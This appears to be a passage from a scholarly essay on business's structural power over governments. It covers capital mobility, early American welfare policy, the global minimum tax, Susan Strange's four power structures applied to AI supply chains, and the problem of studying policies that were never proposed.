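A tax on uninvested profits is also hard to collect. Owners gain by passing off consumption as investment, so officials have to decide, for example, whether a company's country house is a conference centre or a home for its chairman. They also have to trace money that crosses borders, and if they can't, the argument about mobile capital fails. Chile's tax agency spent almost two decades trying to see taxpayers' checking accounts. Acemoglu (2005), in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, points to a long line of research on states that lack the power to tax and regulate their economies. Such a state may have to rely on a cruder tax that it can collect, such as the tax on all receipts that cut investment to 16.7 in the example. It depends on investors no more than a stronger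 state does, but it has fewer ways of taxing them without losing investment.

### What kind of investor the model requires

Owners respond to a future tax only if they expect it. Coram contrasts two ways of modelling investment. Neoclassical economists assume that investors care about consumption and plan for it, while Marxian economists treat investment as depending mainly on what firms accumulated in the previous period. Suppose the owner in the example reinvests half of whatever she has left after tax. An expected tax then has no effect on her, and she invests 50. A tax of 50 percent on all receipts cuts her investment to 25 as soon as it applies, because she has less to invest. If most firms behave this way, a government can announce taxes on spending well in advance without much harm, but it has to be careful with any tax that reduces their cash.

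The planning investor also has to want the return. She gives up consumption now so that she, or someone she cares about, can consume more later. A steady tax doesn't change how much she invests because it takes the same share of what she could consume now and later. It is not obvious how to apply this to a foundation that never spends its capital, or to a firm run by AI systems with no owner waiting for the proceeds.

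Finally, she has to be able to choose when to invest. An owner who can spend this year and invest in three years can avoid the period when she expects the tax to rise. A mining company whose licence lapses unless it starts digging by December cannot delay, so it will open the mine on time if the mine is still worth opening after the tax.

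## Why capital's ability to leave makes the dependence vary

Lindblom compared the market to a prison and wrote as though every market democracy faced much the same pressure from investors. His critics replied that market economies differ widely in how they tax companies and how much they spend on welfare, so governments must have a lot of room to choose their policies even under that pressure.

Hacker and Pierson accept that policy varies this much, and they explain it with four propositions. They argue that the threat of disinvestment has to be credible, that it does not dictate policy, that firms' interests differ, and that only some policies provoke it. Employers worry about a social programme if they have to pay for it or if it makes workers harder to hire, and they worry less if they get something in return. The threat's credibility depends largely on how easily firms can move to another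 jurisdiction.

A company can move between states in a federation more easily than between countries, because it keeps the same currency and most of the same customers. One prediction is therefore that state governments will be more reluctant than national ones to impose costs on employers.

### American states before the New Deal

Hacker and Pierson test this on the early American welfare state. Before 1929, the Supreme Court and the dominant Republican Party kept the federal government out of most social policy, leaving it to the states. The great exception was the pension system for Union veterans of the Civil War, which at its peak took 37 percent of federal spending. Employers did not object, because the money came from tariffs that northern manufacturers wanted, and spending it removed an argument for cutting the tariffs.

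The industrial states were about as developed and as unionized as many European countries that already had social insurance, yet no state passed old-age, health or unemployment insurance before 1929. The laws that did pass cost most employers little. Workmen's compensation replaced unpredictable lawsuits over injuries, and in a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers 95 percent of employers favoured automatic compensation. By 1921, 41 states limited women's working hours, which few firms minded. A minimum wage for women would have cost more, and in the industrial Midwest and Northeast only Massachusetts adopted one, where the only penalty for violations was bad publicity. Six states had old-age pension laws by 1929, but they let each county decide whether to take part, and only about 1,000 people nationwide received a pension.

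The states were not reluctant to spend in general, as their combined budgets with local governments show.

| State and local spending, millions of dollars | 1902 | 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 300 | 2,527 |
| Highways | 175 | 1,809 |
| Public welfare | 37 | 157 |
| Total | 1,145 | 8,335 |

Schools and roads attract investors, and their share of spending rose from about 41 to 52 percent. The share for public welfare fell from about 3 to 2 percent.

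Lobbying would explain much of this evidence just as well. If employers want roads and oppose pensions, and have enough influence over state legislators, they will get roads and no pensions whether or not they can leave. The geography of reform is ambiguous for the same reason. Montana was the only state where most counties approved pensions. It had almost no industry to lose, but it also had few industrialists to lobby against pensions.

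The best evidence that capital's ability to leave mattered is that reformers kept trying to make the states act together. They drafted model statutes for many legislatures to adopt and negotiated compacts between states, although the chance of success was tiny. An agreement with Ohio would help reformers in Pennsylvania only if people there feared losing business to Ohio, since it would do nothing to weaken Pennsylvania's manufacturers' lobby. Official commissions cited the same fear as their reason for postponing reform, though they may have been repeating what employers told them.

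### The move to Washington

The Social Security Act of 1935 created national old-age insurance and made unemployment insurance practically compulsory in every state. Most employers opposed it. Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who sat on the government's advisory council, thought about 5 percent of them favoured such legislation. But a company could not escape a federal payroll tax by expanding in another state.

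The design of American unemployment insurance, which Paul Raushenbush and Elizabeth Brandeis worked out in Wisconsin in 1933, made use of the fact that employers can leave a state more easily than the country. The federal government taxed payrolls nationwide and gave employers a credit for what they paid into their own state's scheme, so a state could no longer save its employers money by refusing to set one up.

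Any of several other changes since 1929 might have produced a Social Security Act, even if firms could still leave as easily as before. By 1933 a third of American workers had no job and private investment had collapsed, so employers had less left to withhold. The 1932 election gave the Democrats a majority of 311 to 116 in the House of Representatives and put business's closest allies out of power. Unions were growing, and a mass movement was demanding old-age pensions.

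Hacker and Pierson acknowledge all of them but emphasise the move to Washington. The states' behaviour during the slump supports this emphasis. Voters in the states also wanted unemployment insurance, yet only Wisconsin had a scheme running before the federal law was imminent. Empty treasuries help to explain why states did not expand relief, but explain less well why they did not adopt insurance that employers would have paid for.

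Peter Swenson, another scholar of the welfare state, argues instead that the Act's designers anticipated what large employers would come to support and wrote it accordingly. If so, business had more influence over the Act than its open opposition suggests. Employers' hostility did fade, and in a 1939 *Fortune* survey only 17.3 percent of executives wanted to repeal Social Security. But as Hacker and Pierson reply, firms often come to accept a law they cannot undo. They also found little direct evidence that the designers wrote the Act with employers' later support in mind. Swenson's best quotation comes from Edwin Witte, the Act's chief architect, who said in the same statement that unemployment insurance could probably pass without a single employer's support.

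States still competed for firms after the Act. Southern Democrats, whose region used low wages to attract firms, won the exclusion of farm and domestic workers and more freedom for states to set their own unemployment benefits. Concern for business confidence also persisted after the move. Witte recorded it as one reason the government phased in payroll taxes over three years.

### Differences between countries

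If governments cut taxes because they need investment, company taxes should fall where investment has been weak. Swank found this pattern in the 16 democracies he studied between 1965 and 1984. It was stronger during economic crises, when weak investment also went with cuts in personal income tax. This fits the idea that officials fear disinvestment most when jobs are scarce. But Swank called the response "relatively small" and concluded that governments had choices. Some may have combined lower company taxes with policies that served their voters. A government might also cut taxes in a slump to revive demand, even if no firm could leave.

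In *Market Integration and Domestic Politics*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998, the political scientist Geoffrey Garrett compared the growth of trade and capital mobility in 14 rich democracies from 1966 to 1990 with the strength of left parties and the structure of labour markets. Global markets grew, but there was no general decline in the left or organized labour. His next chapter, *Economic Policy*, examines the common assumption that left parties survived only by giving up their traditional economic policies. The evidence is mixed. As markets opened, strong left parties and unions were increasingly associated with larger fiscal expansions, which do not fit the prison image, but also with lower company taxes and higher interest rates.

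Later statistical work on 18 democracies between 1982 and 2008 did find that trade and capital mobility pushed company tax rates down, but other factors mattered too. Governments reacted to the American tax reform of the 1980s, and rates fell more slowly in countries where employers and unions coordinate closely. High public debt and left-leaning voters also held back tax changes.

Tax rates can be a misleading measure of what companies pay. The average corporate rate in the rich democracies fell from 45 percent in 1981 to 34 percent in 1998, but governments also abolished many of the credits and exemptions that had reduced the tax on reinvested profits. Ganghof points out in his *Introduction* to a book on income taxation that the rate cuts did not generally reduce revenue, which is partly why many scholars doubted that tax competition had caused them.

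Governments kept taxing profits but gave up the deductions that protect investment, which is odd on Przeworski and Wallerstein's reasoning. A likely explanation is that a company can move its profits without moving its factory. If a German subsidiary pays a large royalty to a sister company in a tax haven, the profit appears in the haven while the machines stay in Germany. An investment credit does nothing to prevent this, because the incentive to shift profits comes from the gap between the two tax rates. A government worried about profits leaving on paper therefore has a reason to lower its rate and pay for the cut by removing deductions.

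Capital's ability to leave also varies within a country, which national averages don't show. An index of capital mobility gives Argentina one score for each year, but Fairfield found that its government in the mid-2000s feared money would leave the banks, yet kept raising taxes on soy. A study that compares mobility scores with tax rates averages over such cases, so it may find a small effect even if fear of exit decided some of them.

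### Changing where firms can go

In all these studies, governments have to accept that firms can leave. Farrell and Newman (2015), in *Structuring Power*, instead treat firms' ability to leave as something that governments and companies fight over. They define structuring power as the ability to shape exit options, and describe two ways of using it. A state can apply its own rules beyond its borders, so that a firm that leaves is still subject to them. It can also persuade or press other states to adopt similar rules, so that the firm gains little by leaving.

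*Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016) describes how European privacy law let regulators restrict transfers of personal data to countries whose rules they considered too weak. A company that moved its data processing abroad to avoid European standards still had to meet them. Regulators could bargain because firms wanted the data and access to the European market.

Companies can use the same methods. In Farrell and Newman's other example, accounting, businesses used their influence over an international standards board to narrow the differences between European and American rules, which gave them more opportunity to move between the two. International agreement therefore does not always restrict firms' movement, and its effect depends largely on who writes the common rule.

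A country that tries to stop profits from leaving has to deal with the places that receive them, so it usually takes many governments to keep profits from escaping tax.

### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax is an attempt to do this for large multinational companies. Governments working through the OECD agreed on its outline in 2021. It covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15 percent on their profits in each country where they operate.

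Suppose a Swedish group makes a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, when the agreed minimum is 15 percent. The host country can collect the missing 10 through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, Sweden collects the 10 from the parent company. If Sweden does not, other countries where the group operates can charge it. A host that keeps its low rate without a top-up tax therefore loses revenue to another country and saves the company nothing. American states that refused to set up unemployment insurance after 1935 were in much the same position.

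The calculation exempts some profit, in proportion to the group's payroll and physical assets in the country, so governments can still compete for factories to some extent. The tax falls most heavily on profits that a group books in countries where it has few staff.

The United States did not accept the arrangement for its own companies. A proposal for retaliatory taxes, known as Section 899, preceded a compromise in January 2026, according to Grant Thornton's *OECD Side-by-Side Pillar 2*. The OECD announced in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* that 147 countries and jurisdictions had agreed to the compromise. Baker McKenzie's *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package Released* (2026) explains that groups with an American parent can choose to be exempt from other countries' cross-border top-up taxes for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026.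 To qualify, the parent's country must have its own minimum rate and tax the income of foreign subsidiaries, among other conditions. Only the United States qualified at the time of the agreement, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Pillar Two General Overview of Side-by-Side Package* (2026). The compromise did not cancel the groups' reporting duties for 2024 and 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026).

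The pressure for this exemption came from the US government, which could apply it because companies from the other countries invest and earn money in the United States. American multinationals gained without having to threaten to leave any country.

The exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes, so an American group still pays the top-up in a country that charges one. If the group books profits in a low-tax country without a top-up tax, only American rules apply, so that country can again attract American groups by undercutting its neighbours. The exemption also gives other multinationals a reason to prefer an American parent company, although moving a headquarters is expensive and would subject them to American taxes.

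Governments were still writing the compromise into law in late 2026. The *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026) records that Sweden's parliament approved it on 25 November, after the lower houses in Germany and the Netherlands had passed their bills, and that Australia was consulting on a draft. Saudi Arabia announced that month that it would introduce a domestic top-up tax in January 2027, even though leaving American groups untaxed had become more attractive.

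In early November, Poland's parliament passed a corporate tax rate of 22 percent, well above the 15 percent minimum, for companies with more than €50 million of Polish revenue and for members of groups subject to the minimum tax. The bill then went to the president. A multinational can still save up to 7 percentage points by booking profits where the rate is 15 percent. Without the minimum, it could have saved up to 22 points, and an American group may still be able to save more than 7.

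## Strange's structural power: who sets the terms for everyone else

Lindblom's theory deals only with governments' need for business investment. Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, used the term structural power in a wider sense that also covers one government's power over others, as when governments gave way to another government and exempted American companies from part of the global minimum tax.

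### Relational and structural power

In *States and Markets* (1988), Strange defined relational power as getting another actor to do something it would not otherwise do. In 1940, for example, Germany made neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory. Structural power is the ability to shape the framework in which others have to act. Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure* quotes Strange's short version, "the power to decide how things shall be done". Her example was the American way of trading wheat and maize, in which buyers and sellers use futures contracts to protect themselves against price changes. The Soviet Union accepted this arrangement when it bought grain, without any American official having to press it.

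People who face structural power can still choose, but someone else has determined their options and what they lose by choosing each one. Strange traced the ability to set these terms to four sources, which she called structures.

**Security.** Whoever can protect people from violence, or threaten them with it, gains influence over other matters too. In both world wars, British and American warships stopped neutral merchant ships and could seize any that lacked a certificate approving the voyage and cargo, so neutral traders came to follow the allies' rules.

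**Power over production** is control over what people produce, how they produce it and for what reward. In the 1950s the international oil companies knew how to find and sell oil, and the governments that owned the oilfields did not. A government could refuse the companies' terms, but this was rarely worthwhile because the royalties were much larger than the other income it could get.

Strange defined power in **finance** as control over credit. She argued that advanced economies invest credit, which banks can create without anyone saving the money first. A firm can therefore invest by borrowing from a bank, whereas the owner in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model has to consume less. After 1945, the United States gained influence over the Western European governments that took Marshall Aid because it could offer them credits in dollars, which suppliers everywhere accepted.

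**Knowledge** includes technology, beliefs and the channels through which people learn things. The oil-producing governments could challenge the companies only after learning how the business worked and building up their finances from royalties.

Strange did not rank the four structures, because each affects the others. She treated trade as secondary because she thought these structures determine how it works.

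### A case that divides Strange and Lindblom

Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position, which depends on investment. For Strange, a navy, a central bank or a church can also have structural power, and that power may rest on rules or beliefs unrelated to investment. She even discussed the Mafia. Culpepper later drew on both traditions when he proposed treating structural power as the mutual dependence of states and firms.

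The two ideas lead to different conclusions about the conflict over Swiss banking secrecy. For decades Swiss law protected foreigners who hid money from their own tax authorities, and Switzerland's large banking industry wanted to keep this business. By Lindblom's reasoning, the banks had structural power over the Swiss government, so secrecy should have been safe. The American government also had reason to be lenient with the largest Swiss banks, because the collapse of one could have damaged the American economy.

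On Strange's reasoning, Swiss bank secrecy was vulnerable as soon as Washington decided to attack it, because the United States sets the terms on which banks do business in dollars. American prosecutors pursued both large and small banks. Wegelin, a private bank founded in 1741, had no branches outside Switzerland, yet it pleaded guilty in a New York court in 2013 and closed. Switzerland later agreed to send other countries information about their residents' accounts automatically.

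Strange's verdict fits the outcome better, but Lindblom's mechanism probably helped cause it. The banks needed the American market, and the Swiss government did not want to lose its banks, so American pressure on the banks also pushed the government to change Swiss law.

### The difficulty of testing the idea

Strange's framework has four sources of power and no rule for weighing them, so an analyst can use it to explain almost any result afterwards. For example, when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, France probably had more men and aircraft than Germany but did not resist. Strange attributed this to ideas, specifically the disagreement between Britain and France over whether the Versailles settlement was wise. She may have been right, but if France had resisted, she could have credited its army instead. The framework therefore did not predict either outcome.

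Her argument that American power had lasted has the same weakness. In the 1980s many scholars thought the United States was in decline, and Strange replied that it had kept its structural power but might have changed its mind about how to use it. This lets her treat American successes as evidence of structural power and explain any failure as a change of mind. Strange openly said that she was not offering a predictive theory. She thought searching for laws of the world economy was a waste of effort, and wanted a method for asking who benefits from an arrangement and who bears the risk.

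Some scholars consider the framework's breadth an advantage. *Strangely inspired* defends a modified version of it because it covers several domains of power and the connections between them. *Power, structural power, and American decline* argues that debates about American decline have swung so wildly because they rest on comparisons of national capabilities. Drezner (2026), in *Network and Structural Power*, explains one difference between capabilities and structures. A government that sends troops to one country cannot use them in another, but after cutting one bank off from a payment network, it can threaten the next just as easily.

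These are good reasons to study structural power, but they don't tell a researcher how much of it a country has.

### Winecoff's measure of network position

The political scientist William Kindred Winecoff tried to measure structural power in *Why Is the U.S. Still So Important in the Post-Crisis Global Financial System?* (2016). He noted that Strange had admitted she had neither a theory of structural power nor a method for examining it, which limited her influence among American scholars. He built on the network model of finance in *The Political Economy of Global Finance* (Oatley, Winecoff and colleagues, 2013), which shifted attention from individual actors to the relations between them.

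*Structural power and the global financial crisis* (Winecoff, 2015) treats each country's banking sector as a point in a network and the financial ties between sectors as links. Each link has a size and a direction, so money that German banks placed in the United States counts separately from money that American banks placed in Germany. The paper compares countries' prominence in the network before and after the 2008 crisis. Although the crisis began in American property and financial markets, the United States became more prominent. Continental Europe became less prominent, and Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa did not enter the network's core.

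Measures of this kind capture more than the size of a country's banks. Xu and Corbett (2019), in *Using Network Method to Measure Financial Interconnection*, adapted eigenvector centrality, in which a country's score depends on the scores of the countries it is linked to. Suppose a central country is linked to three others, one of which is also linked to a fifth, and all the links are the same size. If the central country scores 1, the two countries linked only to it score 0.54 each and the fifth scores 0.41, although all three have just one link. Xu and Corbett also found the United States and the United Kingdom at the core of global banking.

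To explain why the United States stayed there, Winecoff used a model called fitness plus preferential attachment. New links go to countries that are attractive in themselves and to countries that already have many links. In its standard form,

probability that the next link goes to country *i* = *f*ᵢ*k*ᵢ / Σ *f*ⱼ*k*ⱼ

where *f* is a country's fitness, or quality, and *k* is the number of links it already has. Take an old centre with 50 links and a quality of 1, and a challenger with 10 links and a quality of 2. The next link goes to the old centre with a probability of 50 in 70, or 71 percent, although the challenger is twice as good. On average the challenger catches up only when each has about 250 links. If the two were equally good, the old centre would on average keep its five-to-one lead indefinitely. Winecoff's own illustration was Microsoft Office, which he used because his colleagues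 could open the files, even though he no longer thought it better than its rivals.

The model explains how a country could stay central after losing its original advantages. But a country that was still the best place to do business would stay central too, so the banking data alone can't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart would require a measure of how good a country is for business that doesn't depend on its number of links.

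Winecoff (2020), in *"The persistent myth of lost hegemony," revisited*, extended the method to three of Strange's four structures (finance, security and knowledge) and to trade in place of the fourth, production. He concluded that some accounts had overstated China's rise, and that emerging economies that had gained prominence had done so mostly at Europe's expense.

This work answers part of the criticism, because anyone can check whether a country's position has changed, but it does not show that a central country can impose its terms. Drezner's example is Russian gas. Before 2022, American, European and Russian policymakers all believed that control of the pipelines gave Russia structural power over Europe. After the invasion of Ukraine, Europe found other suppliers at some cost, while Russia could not redirect the gas to China without new pipelines that would take at least a decade to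 build. Europe was therefore less dependent than it had seemed, and Russia had less leverage, but a map of gas flows in 2021 would not have shown whether either side had alternatives.

### The four structures applied to AI

Chips and data centres belong mainly to the production structure, and no country controls all of it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the United States has many of the leading chip designers and cloud companies but relies heavily on Asia for manufacturing, memory and packaging. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, needs specialized lasers and optics from other firms. The power a bottleneck gives its owner depends on market share, how long customers would need to switch, how much stock they hold and how quickly a rival could build new capacity.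 Using that power encourages customers to stockpile and look for substitutes.

AI models belong to both the production and knowledge structures, because companies build products with them and people go to them for answers. A developer can decide who gets access to a model and what it will refuse to do. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that a few private companies largely decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. States still have power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves.

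Financing comes before both. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a sequence in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capable systems possible, and those systems may or may not raise productivity. Investors' expectations of productivity then determine how much more they finance. This resembles Strange's account of credit, since companies can build data centres on the strength of profits they have not yet earned. Investors influence which systems are available to everyone else.

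Control over what is known also includes what a provider learns from its users. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, distinguishes the power to deny access to a network from the power to gather information from what passes through it. Drezner's example of gathering information is Google's ability to detect epidemics from searches. If its contracts and the law allow it to examine users' conversations, a company whose model millions of people consult at work could learn much about their employers.

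AI companies also depend on states for security. Even if a cloud company can refuse to build in a country, it can't defend a data centre there against missiles. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes data centres as strategic targets and reports that Iran warned American companies that it regarded as legitimate military targets in the Gulf.

### Classification and measurement in the 2026 papers

Herrera applies Strange's theory to AI. He argues that countries outside the frontier may adopt AI widely without controlling the finance, infrastructure or technology behind it, with Spain and Chile as brief illustrations. He states that he tests no hypothesis with a dataset and that his propositions still need empirical validation. His framework is therefore a classification, but researchers could test his claim about adoption by comparing countries' use of AI with their ownership of the systems they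 use.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) also sorts power into kinds: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical, which overlap with Strange's four. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) uses network theory to describe "technological swing states", which deal with both the United States and China without committing to either, but it does not calculate their positions. *AI Sovereignty* includes a chart of national power in units of computing speed and two percentages for sovereignty, but it describes these measures as notional and qualitative, so they should not be read as estimates.

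*Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026) tracks a network of semiconductor firms from 2015 to 2025. It measures, among other things, betweenness, which is high when a firm lies on many of the shortest paths between other firms. NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them, became increasingly important intermediaries. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) looks for chokepoints by grouping companies and governments into clusters and counting the links each company or government has outside its own cluster. Amazon, among the ten highest scorers, had 263. In the part of the network concerned with AI models, the French developer Mistral AI had 64.

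These counts can identify firms whose failure would disrupt many others, but some firms with many links may be easy to replace. The counts can also understate the importance of a firm like ASML, which is the only source of the most advanced chipmaking machines but sells them to only a handful of chipmakers. In other cases, they can attribute power to the wrong actor. Since 2022 the American government has restricted which advanced chips NVIDIA may sell to China, against the company's wishes, even though NVIDIA's position makes it look like the company that decides who gets them.

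## Anticipated reactions and policies that were never proposed

When Richard Hatcher ran for mayor of Gary, Indiana, in 1967, he promised a local law against water pollution and an agency to enforce it. United States Steel had built the city to house workers for its mill, which had been the largest polluter of Lake Michigan for decades. Each day, the mill's sewers emptied more than 600 million gallons of water, containing about a ton of cyanide, into the lake and the Grand Calumet River. Hatcher won, but the city still had no such law when he ran for re-election in 1971, and his platform promised one only "if it seems advisable".

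U.S. Steel's central place in Gary's economy does not by itself explain why the city never passed the law. Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, gives several reasons. Hatcher had no majority on the city council in his first term, and for three years he did not control the health board. His senior officials gave the river a low priority and knew little about its condition. They faced little public pressure, partly because the currents carried the mill's waste towards Chicago's water supply and away from Gary's. They also feared, without saying so, that U.S. Steel would leave if the city pressed it.

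In 1971 Hatcher was finally able to appoint his own health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, who went to the mill with a search warrant and took samples from the river. Hatcher then gained a council majority too, but still did not act against the water pollution, so a lack of votes and information cannot fully explain his inaction. Nor can fear of U.S. Steel, because the same administration was pursuing the same mill over air pollution, with moderate success. Most likely, fear of losing the mill was enough to stop a measure that would have helped few local voters, since the people who drank the water lived in Chicago, whereas the smoke affected Gary's own residents.

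### The rule of anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of caution the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their actions to the response they expect from someone who can help or hurt them. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) gives the example of a government that keeps its tax on profits low because it knows that the owner of a giant corporation would otherwise move the company elsewhere.

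If officials adjust early enough to the reaction they expect from business, there is no threat, conflict or vote to record. A researcher can see only that nobody proposed or adopted the policy. But the policy would also be missing if officials agreed with business, or if nobody wanted it. Officials may also have feared a reaction that would never have come.

These explanations look alike until circumstances change or more evidence turns up. The table gives what each of them predicts.

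| Why nobody proposed the policy | If firms could no longer leave | In officials' papers | Where a similar government adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials rightly feared losing investment | Officials propose it | Forecasts of lost investment | Investment fell |
| Officials wrongly feared losing investment | Officials propose it | Forecasts of lost investment | Investment held up |
| Officials agreed with business | Still no proposal | Arguments against the policy itself | Either |
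| Nobody wanted the policy | Still no proposal | Few mentions and no drafts | Either |

Pierson (2015), in *Goodbye to Pluralism?*, distinguishes anticipated reactions from agenda control, since the two are easily confused. A legislative leader who refuses to schedule a bill is controlling the agenda, and researchers can study both the bill and the refusal. With anticipated reactions, the weaker side decides not to try because a fight would use up resources and the stronger side may retaliate.

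Open conflicts are therefore a biased sample. Suppose unions want 100 laws that employers oppose. They have an even chance of winning each of 20 laws and a one-in-ten chance of winning each of the other 80, so they campaign only for the 20. Employers lose ten of these fights. A researcher who counts votes will conclude that the two sides are equally strong, although employers have got their way on 90 of the 100 laws.

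Pierson applies this reasoning to a study by Mark Smith, who found that a united American business community was not especially likely to win on issues that reached the political agenda. Pierson replies that these were the issues on which opponents of business already thought they had a chance. That is a good reason not to treat Smith's result as proof that power is dispersed, but it is not evidence of hidden power, because business would have the same mixed record if power really were dispersed. Pluralists such as Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger took roughly this position in the original debate, where their main reply was that researchers cannot study what they cannot observe.

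### What people ask for and what they want

Researchers could instead compare what each group asks for with what it gets, but groups tend to ask for what they think is achievable. Hacker and Pierson call such preferences strategic. In their account, a group will campaign for the less bad of two options far from what it wants if the government is considering nothing else. Unions that want a corporate tax rate of 35 percent, for example, will campaign for 18 percent if the only alternative is 17. If they win, a researcher who relies on their public statements will record that they got exactly what they wanted.

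Employers' stated views can mislead in the same way. Most business representatives in Wisconsin opposed the state's unemployment insurance bill, but employers there soon became enthusiastic once it had passed, because neighbouring states were considering more expensive schemes. Statements made before a reform looked likely are a better guide than later ones. In 1931, for example, Gerard Swope of General Electric, who was more open to federal involvement than most executives, told Congress that industry should deal with its own welfare problems.

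Officials have strategic preferences too, which complicates the rival explanation that they simply agree with business. A finance minister may sincerely agree that a tax on capital is a bad idea, but if her reason is that capital would leave, her agreement results from the state's dependence on it. It would help to know whether she would support the tax if every other country had it.

### Crenson's study of air pollution

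In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, the political scientist Matthew Crenson (1971) asked why some American cities ignored dirty air for years while others acted. He compared Gary with East Chicago, a neighbouring steel town with similar pollution. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949, but Gary did so only in 1962. East Chicago had several large companies, whereas U.S. Steel dominated Gary. Crenson found that U.S. Steel had taken little open part in the matter and that its executives had avoided committing themselves. For years, the company's reputation alone discouraged local politicians from raising the issue.

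He then used interviews with local leaders in 51 cities. Where these leaders regarded industry as influential, air pollution was less likely to have become a public issue, even after accounting for how polluted the air was.

Neither comparison is conclusive. Gary also had a stronger party organization than East Chicago, and party leaders may have had their own reasons to avoid a divisive issue. In the larger sample, a reputation for influence may partly result from the silence, since people in a city that has never challenged its main employer may assume it is too strong to challenge.

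The criticism that attracted most attention was that Crenson had assumed people wanted the missing policy. Pluralists argued that workers in Gary might have preferred jobs with smoke to clean air without jobs, and that their critics were listing reforms they themselves favoured. It is fair to assume that people would rather not breathe poison if everything else stays the same, but the workers may have doubted that they would keep their jobs if the air were cleaned up.

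The political theorist Keith Dowding accepted that the people of Gary may have feared for their jobs. According to *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005), he thought pollution controls throughout the United States would serve them best, because no town would then be at a disadvantage, with worldwide controls if foreign steelmakers then took the business. If he is right, the people of Gary did want clean air but didn't ask for it because they depended on a company that could expand elsewhere. Part of the difficulty would have remained even if U.S. Steel had been unable to leave, because making steel cleanly costs more.

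Greer's account offers some evidence about what they wanted. By the early 1970s Gary's environmental campaigners were concentrating on air pollution, and a court had upheld the city air pollution board's strong order against the mill. But national concern about pollution had grown by then, so this is weak evidence of opinion in 1950. East Chicago's 1949 law is better evidence for the earlier period, although a city can pass a law because one determined official wants it.

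### How to test for an unseen constraint

A sudden change in how easily firms can leave is the most useful event for testing whether fear of losing them keeps officials from proposing a policy. If it does, officials should propose the policy soon after leaving becomes harder, as happened when American unemployment insurance became a national matter. If they still propose nothing, and neither the budget nor the governing party has changed, fear of exit was probably not the obstacle. The test also works in reverse, since plans should disappear when leaving becomes easier.

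Governments sometimes make it harder for investors to leave because a policy has already become popular. If the policy is then adopted, the timing is weak evidence that fear of investors leaving had held it back. A change with an outside cause is better evidence. Such changes are easier to find in research on the American presidential veto, which Pierson mentions. Members of Congress who expect a veto may soften or drop a bill, so the number of vetoes is a poor measure of a president's power. But a new president takes office on a known date, and researchers can see which bills Congress then revives. Investors' willingness to leave rarely changes on a known date, so researchers have to look for events that altered it.

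Researchers can use archives to answer the objection to Crenson. A draft law in a ministry's files proves that somebody wanted the policy, and the notes attached to it may explain why it went no further. If officials dropped the draft because it was unconstitutional or would have raised too little money, that is evidence against constraint. The absence of any draft is also evidence against constraint if the ministry routinely drafted laws that business disliked. The files will miss the strongest cases of anticipation, in which officials did not bother to start a draft. Interviews can fill some of that gap, as Fairfield's did for tax proposals in Latin America.

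Officials' forecasts of investment are harder to find but allow a more exact test. If fear of disinvestment matters, then across a large set of proposals with similar support in parliament and among voters, governments should more often drop those that their own economists predicted would cause large losses of investment. Where a government went ahead, researchers can compare the forecast with what happened to see whether the fear was justified. They need to check that the forecast came before the decision, because a minister who has already decided against a tax can commission a gloomy forecast to justify rejecting it.

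The most common method is to compare similar places, and Crenson's pair of cities shows how much the result depends on which places are chosen. The places should differ in how easily firms can leave and in little else. If places whose firms cannot leave are equally inactive, that is evidence against constraint. Comparing industries within one place removes more of the other differences. Hacker and Pierson report that early social legislation in American states often exempted the industries most exposed to out-of-state competition, which fits a fear of losing business. Lobbying would be the better explanation if the exemptions had gone to the industries with the most allies in the legislature, regardless of the competition they faced.

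### Whether the beneficiaries are powerful or lucky

Even if a researcher shows that a government kept a tax low because it feared losing investment, some theorists would deny that investors had power, since the investors did nothing to bring about the result.

The political philosopher Brian Barry defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants, against opposition if necessary. He used "luck" for the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" for the amount by which trying raises that probability. Suppose a bank has a 90 percent chance of a low tax if it does nothing and a 95 percent chance if it lobbies. Its luck is 0.90 and its decisiveness is 0.05. Barry would measure its power by how much opposition it could overcome. By the same reasoning, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's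 do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

Dowding extended the idea to what he called systematic luck. People in some positions regularly get what they want without acting, because of the way society works, and capitalists are his main example. He thought one could tell whether capitalists are powerful or merely lucky by observing whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

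Barry disagreed with this use of his idea. Capitalists can constrain politicians just by going about their normal business, as Lukes and Haglund also argue, so requiring a deliberate response leaves out the mechanism that Lindblom described. Lukes and Haglund add that "luck" explains very little, because an advantage that lasts for decades has causes. Some of those causes are political, since business has less influence over incomes and welfare in Scandinavia than in many other capitalist countries.

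Business may also have worked to create its luck. Hindmoor and McGeechan ask in the title of a 2013 article whether business is lucky "all the way down" or is trying hard to get what it wants without trying. For example, companies lobbied to bring European and American accounting rules closer together, which made it easier for them to leave. Regulators then had to allow for that possibility whether or not anyone lobbied again.

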